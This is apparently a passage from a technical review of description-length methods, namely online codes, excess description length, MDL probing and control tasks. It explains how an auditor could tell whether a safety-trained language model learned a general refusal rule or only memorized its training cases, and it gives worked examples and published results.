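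But a network can memorize and still make confident predictions on new prompts. Suppose, after training on all 1,000 random labels, it assigns probability 0.99 to an arbitrary answer for each new prompt. Its test loss is then 3.33 bits per prompt, as for the overconfident memorizer in the previous section. If the online codelength is still 1,000 bits, EDL is 1,000 − 3,329 = −2,329 bits. The general claim is therefore false without a further condition.

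Donoway and colleagues use such a condition to prove that expected EDL cannot be negative. It requires that, on average, no training step increases the expected loss on new data. They say that training well past the best stopping point can violate the condition, as can algorithms that memorize at the expense of generalization. Their argument for random labels relies on this theorem. For a memorizing network, the argument shows that the codelength and the test loss are both at least as high as chance, but it does not determine the difference between them.

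The condition is also very strict with random labels. A network that starts by giving all answers equal probability already has the lowest possible expected loss, and any confident prediction would raise it. Such a network meets the condition only if its predictions on new cases stay at chance, in which case EDL is zero. A network that starts overconfident can have a positive EDL on random labels, because learning to be less confident improves its predictions.

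In practice, networks that memorize can also be confident on unseen data. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels. As the networks memorized the labels, they became increasingly confident on unseen images, but their test accuracy stayed near chance. If predictions are unrelated to the true labels, confidence raises the average loss above 3.32 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes.

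How negative EDL becomes depends on when the overconfidence begins. In the −2,329 case, the networks that encoded the labels were at chance, and only the final network was overconfident. This could happen if the developer logs the losses in a first pass and then trains for many more passes. If the developer instead trains a network to completion before each block, the networks that encode the labels may be as overconfident as the final one. The codelength then rises to 3,096 bits, and EDL is −233. In both cases, regret minus EDL is about 3,329 bits if the training loss is zero, because this difference depends only on the final network.

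Some experiments did find values near zero. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) used a related measure on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the measure stayed near zero for every training set size, although the network reached high training accuracy. Donoway and colleagues also report that EDL fell to near zero when they randomly permuted the labels in fine-tuning experiments, and that well-tuned training did not produce negative averages. It is thus reasonable to expect zero from well-tuned training, but a developer checking for memorization cannot assume training was well tuned.

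Donoway and colleagues say that a strongly negative EDL on a large dataset shows that the network absorbed information specific to its training set. A value near zero is harder to interpret. A pretrained model that refused correctly before safety training might have a codelength of 30 bits and a test loss of 0.03, which also gives an EDL of zero. The test loss distinguishes this model from the memorizer, so it should be reported alongside EDL. Tuning the temperature on held-out prompts also helps, because it can bring a confident memorizer's test loss back towards chance.

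Attri and Guth's networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed about unseen images, while those trained on random labels agreed on the training images but not on new ones. A developer who can train the model several times could look for disagreement on new prompts, without labelling them, to help detect a lookup. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all the networks might have learned the same shortcut.

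How fast a network fits its training labels is a poor guide to what it learned. Attri and Guth found that networks needed fewer passes over each example when the dataset was larger, even if the labels were random. This was also true when they replaced the images with random pixels and kept the batch size and learning rate fixed. A network can therefore fit its labels faster even when there is no rule to learn, and only the speed at which it learns to predict labels it has not yet trained on is evidence of a rule.

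### Regret and generalization without a test set

Yang and colleagues use regret because it requires no test set. A generalization gap compares training data with new data, and online coding provides both, since every block after the first is new data when the network predicts it and becomes training data afterwards. The rule learner's loss on its last block, 0.05 bits per label, is close to its eventual test loss of 0.03.

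They prove that, under certain conditions, expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. Training a network on each of many sets of labels, drawn from the same source for the same prompts, gives a probability distribution over weights. The description length of a particular set of weights is the negative logarithm of its probability under this distribution. If training involves chance, the bound includes only the information that the weights carry about the labels, not the bits that reflect the random seed.

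This description length is closer to the size of a lookup table than to the length of a rule. If each prompt fully determines its label, redrawing the labels gives the same labels, so the weights have a description length of zero however complicated the rule is. If the labels are coin flips, each draw is different, and a network that memorizes all 1,000 labels stores 1,000 bits about them in its weights. Regret is an upper bound on this amount because it also includes the bits needed to learn the rule. The rule learner's regret is 210 bits even if its weights store nothing about random variation in the labels.

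The theorem applies in what Yang and colleagues call the nearly interpolating regime, where the final network fits almost all of its training labels. More exactly, the final network must give the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer would after seeing the prompts, the training procedure and the final weights. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold if the network fits well and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. The condition fails if the network underfits, or if it memorizes so strongly that the weights almost uniquely identify the labels. They cannot check it directly for deep networks, because nobody can calculate the distribution over trained weights.

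The theorem can fail for strong memorizers, which are the networks a developer wants to detect, but the error is small when the training loss is small. The observer's probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound can be wrong by at most the final network's total loss on the training labels. At a training loss of 0.01 bits per label, that is 10 bits for 1,000 labels. For an underfitted network, the error can be much larger.

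Yang and colleagues then derive a guarantee about test error for a fixed pool of labelled examples split at random into a training set and a test set. As stated, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. It rules out a given number of test errors only if a random split would produce at least that many with a probability below a threshold, which is always smaller than 1 divided by the number of possible splits. Any possible outcome occurs in at least one split, so its probability is never below the threshold. The guarantee therefore allows even a network that gets every test example wrong, however low its regret. The evidence that regret is a sign of generalization has to come from the experiments.

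Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 images from CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size, random seed and weight decay (which keeps the weights small). Among the networks that reached more than 85% training accuracy, regret per label had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or in classification errors. An existing estimate of the information that the weights hold about the training data had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. The best of the other measures, which combined information in the weights with information in the internal representations, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72.

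Across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the correlations were again above 0.9. Three of the networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any description length. All three were small, had too much weight decay, and reached less than 25% training accuracy, so the theorem did not apply to them.

Part of this correlation follows from the way regret is calculated. Dividing the identity by n gives

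regret per label = generalization gap + EDL per label.

The gap is one of the two parts of regret, so the correlation will be high unless EDL per label varies enough to hide the gap's effect. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network had to predict the last of the 40 blocks, about 1,800 images, after training on the other 13,200, so this block is in effect a test set for a nearly finished network. The high correlations show that networks which predicted unseen images well during training also tended to do so at the end. This is useful to know, but less surprising than a link between generalization and an independent measure of complexity would be.

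Regret and the gap may not rise and fall together if networks differ in how much they have to learn. The late learner has a regret of 990 bits and a gap of only 20. All the networks in each experiment learned the same kind of task, so the experiments provide little evidence about such cases. Yang and colleagues did not test language models, and they say the assumption of a near-perfect fit may not hold in large-scale pretraining.

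In safety training, regret is useful when labels are scarce because the developer does not have to set any aside for testing. However, it requires training the model repeatedly. If labels are plentiful, an ordinary test set measures the gap with less computation and without mixing it with EDL.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

Labels that a network cannot predict may still follow a rule that the network is unable to find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* builds this into its definitions by limiting the learner's computing time. The definitions use the program with the shortest expected two-part code among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the time limit. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, and the expected code length of the data under it is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this much computing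 time can use, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program can improve on the short one that gives both sides equal probability. A simple repeating pattern has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. The definitions also cover labels given inputs, as in classification.

The researchers estimate epiplexity from a neural network's training run. Their simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. This area is the regret if they score the training data under the final network. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses the same kind of area to bound the information in a language model, regardless of its parameter count.

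The estimate works best when a network sees each example only once and data is plentiful. The final training loss is then close to the test loss, so regret and EDL are nearly equal. With repeated passes, regret and EDL can differ greatly. For the memorizer trained on coin flips, the area above the final training loss is 1,000 bits, although the labels have almost no epiplexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* warns that overfitting can make this difference important. The estimate is not a strict bound in either direction, because it subtracts one upper bound from another.

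An experiment with cellular automata shows how much the result depends on the learner. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all change together in steps. In the simplest kind, the new value of a cell depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries specifies the whole rule. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state. They compared three rules, known by their numbers:

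| Rule | What happened to the loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly to its best level | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not improve | Low | High |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

The outputs of rule 30 are determined by their inputs, and the rule can be written in eight bits. A learner that applied it 48 times would predict every cell correctly. The trained models, however, predicted the outputs no better than chance. Such a model could fit the outputs only by memorizing them, and its regret and EDL would look the same as for random labels. If a safety-trained model shows a large generalization gap and no positive EDL, the developer can conclude that this model did not learn a general rule from these labels. A larger model, or one trained differently, might still find a rule in them.

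## Probing a model's internal representations by description length

An auditor who has only the weights of a safety-trained model cannot calculate the online codelength of its training, but can calculate one for a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of an input from the model's internal representations. The auditor supplies the labels, for example "harmful" or "harmless" for each of 1,000 prompts. The codelength measures the property's extractability, which is how easily the probe learns to predict the labels from those representations. A shorter codelength, in bits, means the property is more extractable.

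The 120-bit length of the refusal rule left out the bits needed to specify "serious harm", since it assumed a receiver who could already recognize it. A short probe code for harmfulness would mean that the model's representations make the concept easy to apply. But a probe alone cannot show whether the model applies the concept when deciding to refuse.

### Why a probe's accuracy misleads

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the model without changing its weights and records the numbers that one layer produces for each input. The probe learns to predict the labels from these numbers, and the researcher tests it on new inputs. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each class and chooses the class with the highest sum. Other probes are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

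A probe may score well on test data either because the model computed the property and represented it explicitly, or because the representations merely preserve the input and the probe learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input.

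They devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can do by memorizing. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence to one of 45 classes, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "walk" gets the adverb tag, it is labeled an adverb in every sentence. These tags don't follow grammar, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag, and it can only guess the tags of words that weren't in its training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

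Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word by a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The network could therefore have achieved most of its score on the real tags by memorizing words. Dropout, a common method of limiting overfitting by randomly switching off units during training, did not help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. A researcher who relies on selectivity therefore has to search for a suitable probe.

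Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. But accuracy on a control task can depend on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels. Although the labels are random, each depends on the word's identity, which a representation can make easy or hard to extract.

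### Two ways to calculate a probe's codelength

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that memorizes may become accurate, but only with many examples or complicated weights, and both increase the number of bits.

Their online code follows the usual protocol, except that they train only the probe and keep the language model fixed. They sent the first 0.1% of the labels with a uniform code and then retrained the probe each time the share of transmitted labels roughly doubled, up to 50%. This requires ten training runs of a small classifier, which take far less compute than repeatedly training a language model.

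The variational code transmits the probe's weights explicitly. Sender and receiver first agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. The sender then describes the trained probe by a second distribution β, which gives each weight a range of values instead of a single one. The codelength is

L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) + E[ Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) ],

where E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The second term is the expected cost of the labels. The first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ) and gives the cost of the weights. Training adjusts β to make the total as small as possible.

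Uncertain weights take fewer bits to send under this code. Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained weight has mean 0.5. If fitting the labels requires a standard deviation of 0.01, the weight takes about 6.1 bits to send. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is good enough, it takes about 0.64 bits. A weight that makes no difference to the labels can keep the prior distribution and takes no bits.

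The bits-back argument justifies these short code lengths, even though the sender has to transmit a definite value for each weight. The sender samples that value from β, using the bits of another message as the source of randomness. Once the receiver has the weights and the labels, it can repeat the training to reconstruct β, work out which bits led to the sampled value, and so recover part of the other message. The recovered bits are subtracted from the code length, and there are more of them when β is wider.

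### The ELMo experiments

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 950,028 training words and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo has an embedding layer, layer 0, which represents each word without its context, and two layers above it that take in the sentence. Each cell of the table gives the result for the real tags followed by the result for the control task:

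| Layer | Accuracy, % | Online code, kilobits | Variational code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real task and the control task differ by less than six points, but the online code for the control task is more than five times as long. A uniform code takes about 5.2 million bits for either set of labels, so the probe compresses the real labels by a factor of 53 and the random ones by a factor of about 10.

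The difference between accuracy and description length is clearest at layer 0, where they rank the real and random tags in opposite order. The probe is more accurate on the random tags because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence, and layer 0 has no information about the sentence. But the probe has to learn the random tags word by word, so their description length is 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real tags.

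The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs, because Voita and Titov's version switches off units that do not shorten the total code length. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the control task kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had to find a small probe by trial and error, whereas training with the variational code determines the probe's size.

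The variational and online codes agree closely, which is surprising because Blier and Ollivier found variational codes several times longer than online ones for image networks. Voita and Titov suspect that the earlier result came from the particular variational method used. The agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on which code is chosen.

They also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained embedding layer but had random weights above it. On a larger tagging dataset, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, with online codes of 192 and 294 kilobits. The trained model had the shorter online code on all seven tasks. The random layers still gave a much shorter code for the tags than the embedding layer alone, which needed 462 kilobits, because they mixed in information from neighbouring words that the probe could use. So a fairly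 short code does not by itself show that a model learned the property in training, and the auditor needs a baseline for comparison.

### How stable the results are

Voita and Titov repeated the first experiment with ten probe designs, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight of the ten designs and lower in the two smallest. The code for the control task was longer in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by codelength.

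The order was more stable than the codelengths themselves. Across the ten probe designs, the online code at layer 1 ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits for the real tags and from 477 to 790 for the control task, so the ratio between them depends partly on the probe. All ten designs were nonlinear and used the same large dataset, and Whitney and colleagues found that rankings by plain codelength can reverse as the dataset grows.

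Codelength and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0). Voita and Titov's codelength for the real tags is shorter at layer 1, but the control task's codelength exceeds it by more at layer 2 (602 kilobits against 419). The codelength for the real tags measures how easily a probe can read them by any means, including recognizing the word. The difference between the two codelengths favours layers where recognizing words is hard. An auditor who wants to know whether harmfulness is easy to read should report the codelength for the real labels and use the control as a check, since the difference can be large just because arbitrary labels are harder to memorize from that layer.

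### Objections and alternatives

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question whether it makes sense to ask how much information a representation holds about a property. They measure it by mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where T is the label and R the representation. H(T) is the average cost of a label in bits when the receiver knows only how common each label is, and H(T | R) is the cost when the receiver also has the representation and can make ideal use of it. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its label, so R holds at most as much as the sentence. But if every sentence has its own distinct representation, an ideal decoder can recover the sentence from R, so R also holds at least as much. The two amounts are therefore equal, whatever the model has learned.

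Measured by mutual information, the representations of a model with random weights contain as much information about whether a prompt is harmful as those of the best safety-trained model, provided that both models give every prompt a distinct representation. An encrypted copy of the prompt would also contain as much. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, since it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. They also object to rewarding selectivity, because memorizing words is a legitimate part of knowing a language.

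The argument is sound, but it concerns an ideal decoder, and real probes have limited data. Pimentel and colleagues encountered this limit when they compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText word vectors, which do not. In theory, BERT's representations must hold at least as much information as fastText's, but the researchers estimated that BERT's held less information about part-of-speech tags in six of eleven languages. They attribute this to finite training sets and recommend that future work define ease of extraction, which a codelength measures.

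Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, give such a definition. They replace the ideal decoder with a learner that has seen N labelled examples, and measure how many bits the representation saves in encoding the next label. Under this definition, processing can make information more available, and a representation can also make predictions worse. With very few examples, a learner using BERT's representations overfitted and did worse than guessing from label frequencies. Summing the savings from N = 0 to n − 1 gives the expected total saving in an online code for n labels. The objection therefore applies to measuring how much information a representation contains, but not to using codelength to measure how easily a given learner can extract it.

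A more practical complaint is that comparing representations through one fixed probe can be unfair. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) choose the best probe for each representation from a family of linear and nonlinear probes. They score each probe by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the labels averaged over the prior on probe weights. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength, and the variational code is an upper bound on it, so the two methods give different estimates of the same kind of quantity.

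On 28 tasks, random representations never scored higher than pretrained ones. Linear probes were seldom the best choice for word-level tasks, and even they could overfit. FastText scored higher than BERT on verb tense and on every word-level task in Turkish, where word endings carry much of the grammar and fastText's use of word fragments helps. An auditor can also account for the choice of probe in an ordinary code by adding the bits needed to name it, which is only 4 bits for the best of 16 designs.

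Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that codelengths seemed necessary largely because the test data were flawed. In 17 datasets commonly used for probing, they found many test items that a probe could answer by memorizing labels from training. Such items made up 97% of the test set in one part-of-speech dataset. On the remaining items, a linear probe scored 83.3% with BERT's representations and 24.8% with those of a randomly initialized BERT. Once they removed the memorizable items, accuracy alone was enough to distinguish the trained model from the random one on most datasets.

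An auditor should follow this advice whichever measure they use, because repetition also shortens a memorizer's code, as it did with the reworded prompts. Voita and Titov's random tags at layer 0, for example, took only about a third of a bit per word to encode.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra's theoretical argument is weaker. They suggest that for simple probes on large datasets, the model's description length follows the classical formula, (d/2) log₂ n bits for d weights and n training examples, and so does not depend on the representation. For a linear probe on Voita and Titov's data, the formula gives about 458,000 bits, nearly five times the length of the whole online code that Voita and Titov measured at layer 1 with a much larger probe. The formula evidently does not hold at this scale. Voita and Titov also found very different model description lengths for real and random tags, although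 the representations, the probe design and the number of labels were the same. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their results are not a general criticism of description-length probing.

### A concept can be present without producing refusals

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined three language models for writing code before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples, which can severely weaken a model's refusals. The researchers trained probes to separate 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 benign ones, using the representation of each prompt's last token. After the harmful fine-tuning, the probes' AUC in the late layers was still above 0.97 for all three models. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance. The models' representations still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones,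 but this was not enough to make the models refuse reliably.

The paper adds that its probes do not show that the original safety mechanism survived, because the researchers trained a new probe for each version of the model. The later probe may have found a different cue. Applying the earlier probe to the later model would be a useful check. Codelengths would also help, since a high AUC does not show how many examples the probe needed. If the code for the 600 labels had grown from 60 bits to 200, the fine-tuning would have made harmfulness harder to read, even though a fully trained probe could still find it.

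The probe may also be detecting something other than harm. If the auditor's harmful prompts come from a search for "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal", a short code may only mean that the model represents these words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem by changing the control task. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer after the researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on these shuffled labels. All 50 main probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for the Llama model and 0.263 for the Qwen model.

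An auditor could shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among prompts that contain the same listed word. A probe that uses only the word would need about as many bits to encode the true labels as the shuffled ones, while a probe that uses more than the word would need fewer bits for the true labels. This test works only if the dataset contains both harmful and harmless prompts for each listed word, and it checks only for shortcuts the auditor has thought of.

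### Before-and-after tests

Pretraining on ordinary text could have taught the model the concept of harmfulness, since people write a great deal about harm. A short code for harmfulness that passes this control therefore does not show that the concept came from safety training. To test that, the auditor needs to probe the model from before and after safety training, using the same prompts in the same order. Suppose the labels of 1,000 prompts take 180 bits to encode before safety training and 170 after. The concept was already easy to read, and safety training can at most have taught the model to act on it. If the code instead fell from 600 bits to 170, safety training probably made the concept easier to read, though the model may still not use it.

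*MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared search models with the BERT models they were trained from. The researchers took 25 versions of BERT, trained with different random seeds, and trained each one further to match related passages of text. They probed each model before and after this further training for the gender and occupation of people described in documents. Compression (the uniform code length divided by the online code length) rose by 9% to 47% for gender, depending on the seed, and by 19% to 38% for occupation. A single pair of models could therefore have given a very different estimate of the training's effect. A developer who can do only one safety-training run should at least repeat the probing with several seeds, and ideally also fine-tune a copy of the original model on unrelated data to see how much that changes the code length.

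Comparing models that behave alike but were trained differently is also informative. *DANGERLENS* (2026) fine-tunes one copy of a model on safe responses only, and another on harmful responses and then on safe ones. Once their behaviour matches, it compares their internal representations by counting the harmful goals and means among the top candidates read from the representations, rather than by codelength. It uses models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and three training runs at each size. The same design would work with codelengths, and any difference would then come from the models' training history, not their current rate of refusal.

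The choice of prompts matters when testing for a lookup table, because safety training might leave a distinctive feature only in the representations of the prompts it covered. A probe that learns to predict refusal from those representations could get a short code by detecting that feature. The auditor should therefore also probe with new requests, and treat a much longer code on them as a sign that the model stored its training cases.

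### Causal tests

To find out whether refusals depend on a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and check whether the refusals change. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) describes a two-step procedure for Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. The first step calculates an online code for a property and for a control task. The second applies LEACE, which transforms the representations so that a linear probe can no longer extract the property. The paper separates the steps because a probe shows only that a property correlates with the representations.

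For a safety-trained model, the auditor would erase harmfulness from the representations at one or more layers, let the model continue, and count its refusals. The auditor would also erase an unrelated property in the same way for comparison, because any large change to the representations may disrupt the model's behaviour. If refusals of harmful requests fall much more when the auditor erases harmfulness, they depended on something that the erasure removed.

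Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' results show why this step is necessary. Gender was easy to extract from their search models, and the models in which it was more extractable did better on questions that called for information about gender. The models also performed differently on questions about men and women. This bias remained when the researchers removed gender from the representations, so they concluded that it came from the queries or the documents. An auditor who relied on codelength alone would have wrongly blamed the representations. Extractability can still help to predict which features a model will learn to rely on.

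Erasure can also mislead the auditor. If refusals continue, the model may be using nonlinear information about harmfulness that LEACE leaves in place, or a copy in a layer the auditor did not alter. If refusals stop, the erased feature may have been a shortcut, because LEACE removes any linear cue that predicts the labels in the auditor's data. With the prompts from the four-word search, that would include the words themselves. The auditor therefore has to use prompts in which harm and the suspected cue vary independently for both the probe and the erasure, and then check refusals on kinds of requests used in neither.

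## Comparing two candidate rules by their codelength

A developer who suspects that a learner has picked up a particular shortcut can test that shortcut against the intended rule. Both rules fit the training data, so the developer collects new inputs on which the two rules give different answers and labels these inputs twice, once according to each rule. The learner then encodes each set of labels. The set that takes fewer bits follows the rule that this learner, after this training, more easily extends to the new inputs.

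In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) used this method to study how small neural networks generalize from very few examples. The method follows an idea Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, that the best continuation of a string is the one that gives the whole string the shortest description.

### The two-extension method

The procedure is a variant of the online code:

1. Send the labels of the training set as the first block. Both rules give the same labels here, so this block adds the same amount to both totals and can be left out.
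2. Label the new inputs according to one rule and send these labels in small blocks. Before each block, retrain the learner from the same starting weights on everything sent so far.
3. Repeat step 2 with the other rule's labels.
4. Average over several random seeds and orderings, and compare the two codelengths.

The training labels come first so that we can see how the learner extends them. If they were shuffled with the new labels, the learner would start learning the new labels before it had seen all the training labels.

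The four-word shortcut and the intended rule do equally well on the skewed refusal data, so the developer adds 100 disputed prompts, 50 harmless ones that contain a listed word and 50 harmful ones that contain none. Suppose the trained model gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9 every time. If the developer sends all 100 labels in a single block, the shortcut's labels take 15 bits and the intended rule's take 332. A model that had only memorized its training prompts would give each answer a probability of 0.5, and both sets of labels would take 100 bits. A lookup makes no predictions for new prompts, so the developer can't write down a set of labels for it, but can still see signs of one when neither code is shorter than a plain list of the labels.

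An auditor who has only the finished model's weights and the disputed prompts can use the single-block version, which is the model's loss under each labelling. Smaller blocks require retraining, but they measure how quickly the model can learn a rule it did not follow at first. If the model switched to the intended rule after 20 disputed prompts and was then as confident in it as it had been in the other rule, encoding the intended labels would take 79 bits instead of 332.

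### Counting or repeating the trained answer

Kharitonov and Chaabouni's simplest experiment trained networks on one example, which mapped a string of *a*'s to a string of equally many *b*'s. A network could learn to count, outputting one *b* for each *a*, or it could repeat the trained output whatever the input. The new inputs were up to ten letters shorter or longer than the trained one.

One of the networks was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a running memory. This version had no attention, the mechanism that lets a network look back at individual input symbols. The codelengths are in nats (1.44 bits each):

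| Letters in the training example | Code for counting | Code for repeating | Runs that counted perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 97.51 | 100% |
| 30 | 0.01 | 72.67 | 97% |
| 20 | 2.49 | 55.67 | 7% |
| 10 | 88.27 | 48.67 | 0% |

With 40 letters, the counting extension took almost no bits to encode, while the repeating extension took about 141. With 10 letters, the repeating extension was shorter, at 70 bits compared with 127 for counting. With 20 letters, few runs counted perfectly and none repeated perfectly, but the codelength was clearly shorter for counting, which shows why codelength is useful alongside a count of correct answers.

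A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, gave the opposite result at every length. Its codelength was always below 11.2 nats for repeating and above 113 nats for counting. Over 97% of the runs repeated the trained output perfectly. A variant with a design similar to that of language models did the same.

The repeating rule, which Kharitonov and Chaabouni call "memorization", gives a definite answer for every new input. That makes it a very simple rule rather than a lookup in the sense used so far, though it is the wrong rule if the designer wanted counting. A similar case in safety would be a model that had trained only on harmful prompts and then refused everything.

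Their composition task used richer training data. The networks learned 40 symbols, each with its own output, and a modifier, "thrice", which means that the output should appear three times. The training set contained "thrice" with only some of the symbols. For the remaining symbols, a network could apply the modifier or ignore it and give the output once:

| Network | Symbols trained with "thrice" | Code for applying it, nats | Code for ignoring it, nats |
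|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 6 | 131.63 | 29.66 |
| Convolutional | 24 | 13.75 | 84.55 |
| Convolutional | 36 | 1.44 | 49.92 |
| LSTM with attention | 6 | 659.85 | 164.43 |
| LSTM with attention | 24 | 263.33 | 157.82 |
| LSTM with attention | 36 | 62.34 | 70.92 |
| Transformer | 6 | 1,235.01 | 53.91 |
| Transformer | 24 | 586.22 | 26.46 |
| Transformer | 36 | 147.83 | 6.36 |

With more training examples of the modifier, the convolutional network, which processes short stretches of its input at a time, switched from ignoring "thrice" to applying it. The LSTM needed more examples to switch, and did so by a small margin. The transformer's codelengths also fell, but mainly because fewer symbols remained to be encoded. However many examples it had trained on, it took about 37 nats per remaining symbol to encode outputs that applied the modifier and about 1.6 to encode outputs that ignored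 it.

In a third task, the networks were trained to output the middle symbol of strings such as *aaaabaaaa*. The middle symbol is also the fifth in strings of this length, so the training data fit both "output the middle symbol" and "output the fifth symbol". The convolutional network's code was shorter for the fifth-symbol rule, and the transformer's was shorter for the middle-symbol rule. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that transformers memorize and other networks learn rules.

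The settings can also change which rule a network favors. In the composition task, representing each symbol by 256 numbers instead of 16 made the transformer's code shorter for applying "thrice" than for the competing rule. Turning off dropout made the LSTM without attention favor repeating its 40-letter answer over counting. Changing only the size of the networks reversed the preference in just 3 of 136 settings.

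The transformer's result also reversed on a larger dataset, SCAN, which pairs written commands with sequences of actions. The training set showed most verbs in combinations but "jump" only alone. The transformer encoded the correct action sequences for new combinations with "jump" in about 7,300 nats, compared with 23,700 for sequences that contained a single jump, but it got almost none of the new combinations entirely right. Part of the saving probably came from later blocks, which it encoded after training on some combinations with "jump". A learner can therefore give the intended rule a much shorter code than the alternative without yet following the intended rule.

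All of these were small networks trained from scratch, and most tasks used a single layer. A pretrained language model has already been trained on many examples of counting and repetition, so we can infer little from these figures about what it would do after one example. But they show that different learners can favour different rules when trained on the same data.

### Predicting which rule will win

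Using these codelengths to explain behaviour is partly circular. The code for the first disputed block depends only on the trained network's predictions, so a network that counts will necessarily have a short code for counting. To predict what a network will learn, researchers need to measure the candidate rules separately from that network.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compares two rules for verb agreement. In one, the verb agrees with the subject, as in English; in the other, it agrees with the nearest noun. The researchers trained small transformers on sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims", in which both nouns are singular or both plural, so the two rules give the same verb. After "my zebra by the yaks", the subject rule gives "swims" and the nearest-noun rule gives "swim". The researchers wrote grammars for both rules and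 scored each by its simplicity and its fit to the training sentences, which amounts to a two-part code. Transformers tended to follow the subject rule on datasets where its grammar scored higher. On a dataset where the nearest-noun grammar scored higher, they did not learn the subject rule.

Across five tasks, networks consistently generalized by sentence structure only if they were trained to predict every word, including those in the input. A single network could also contain both rules. Removing selected attention heads revealed a subnetwork for each rule, even when the whole network mostly followed one. When the training data included added examples that only the subject rule explains, the two no longer coexisted.

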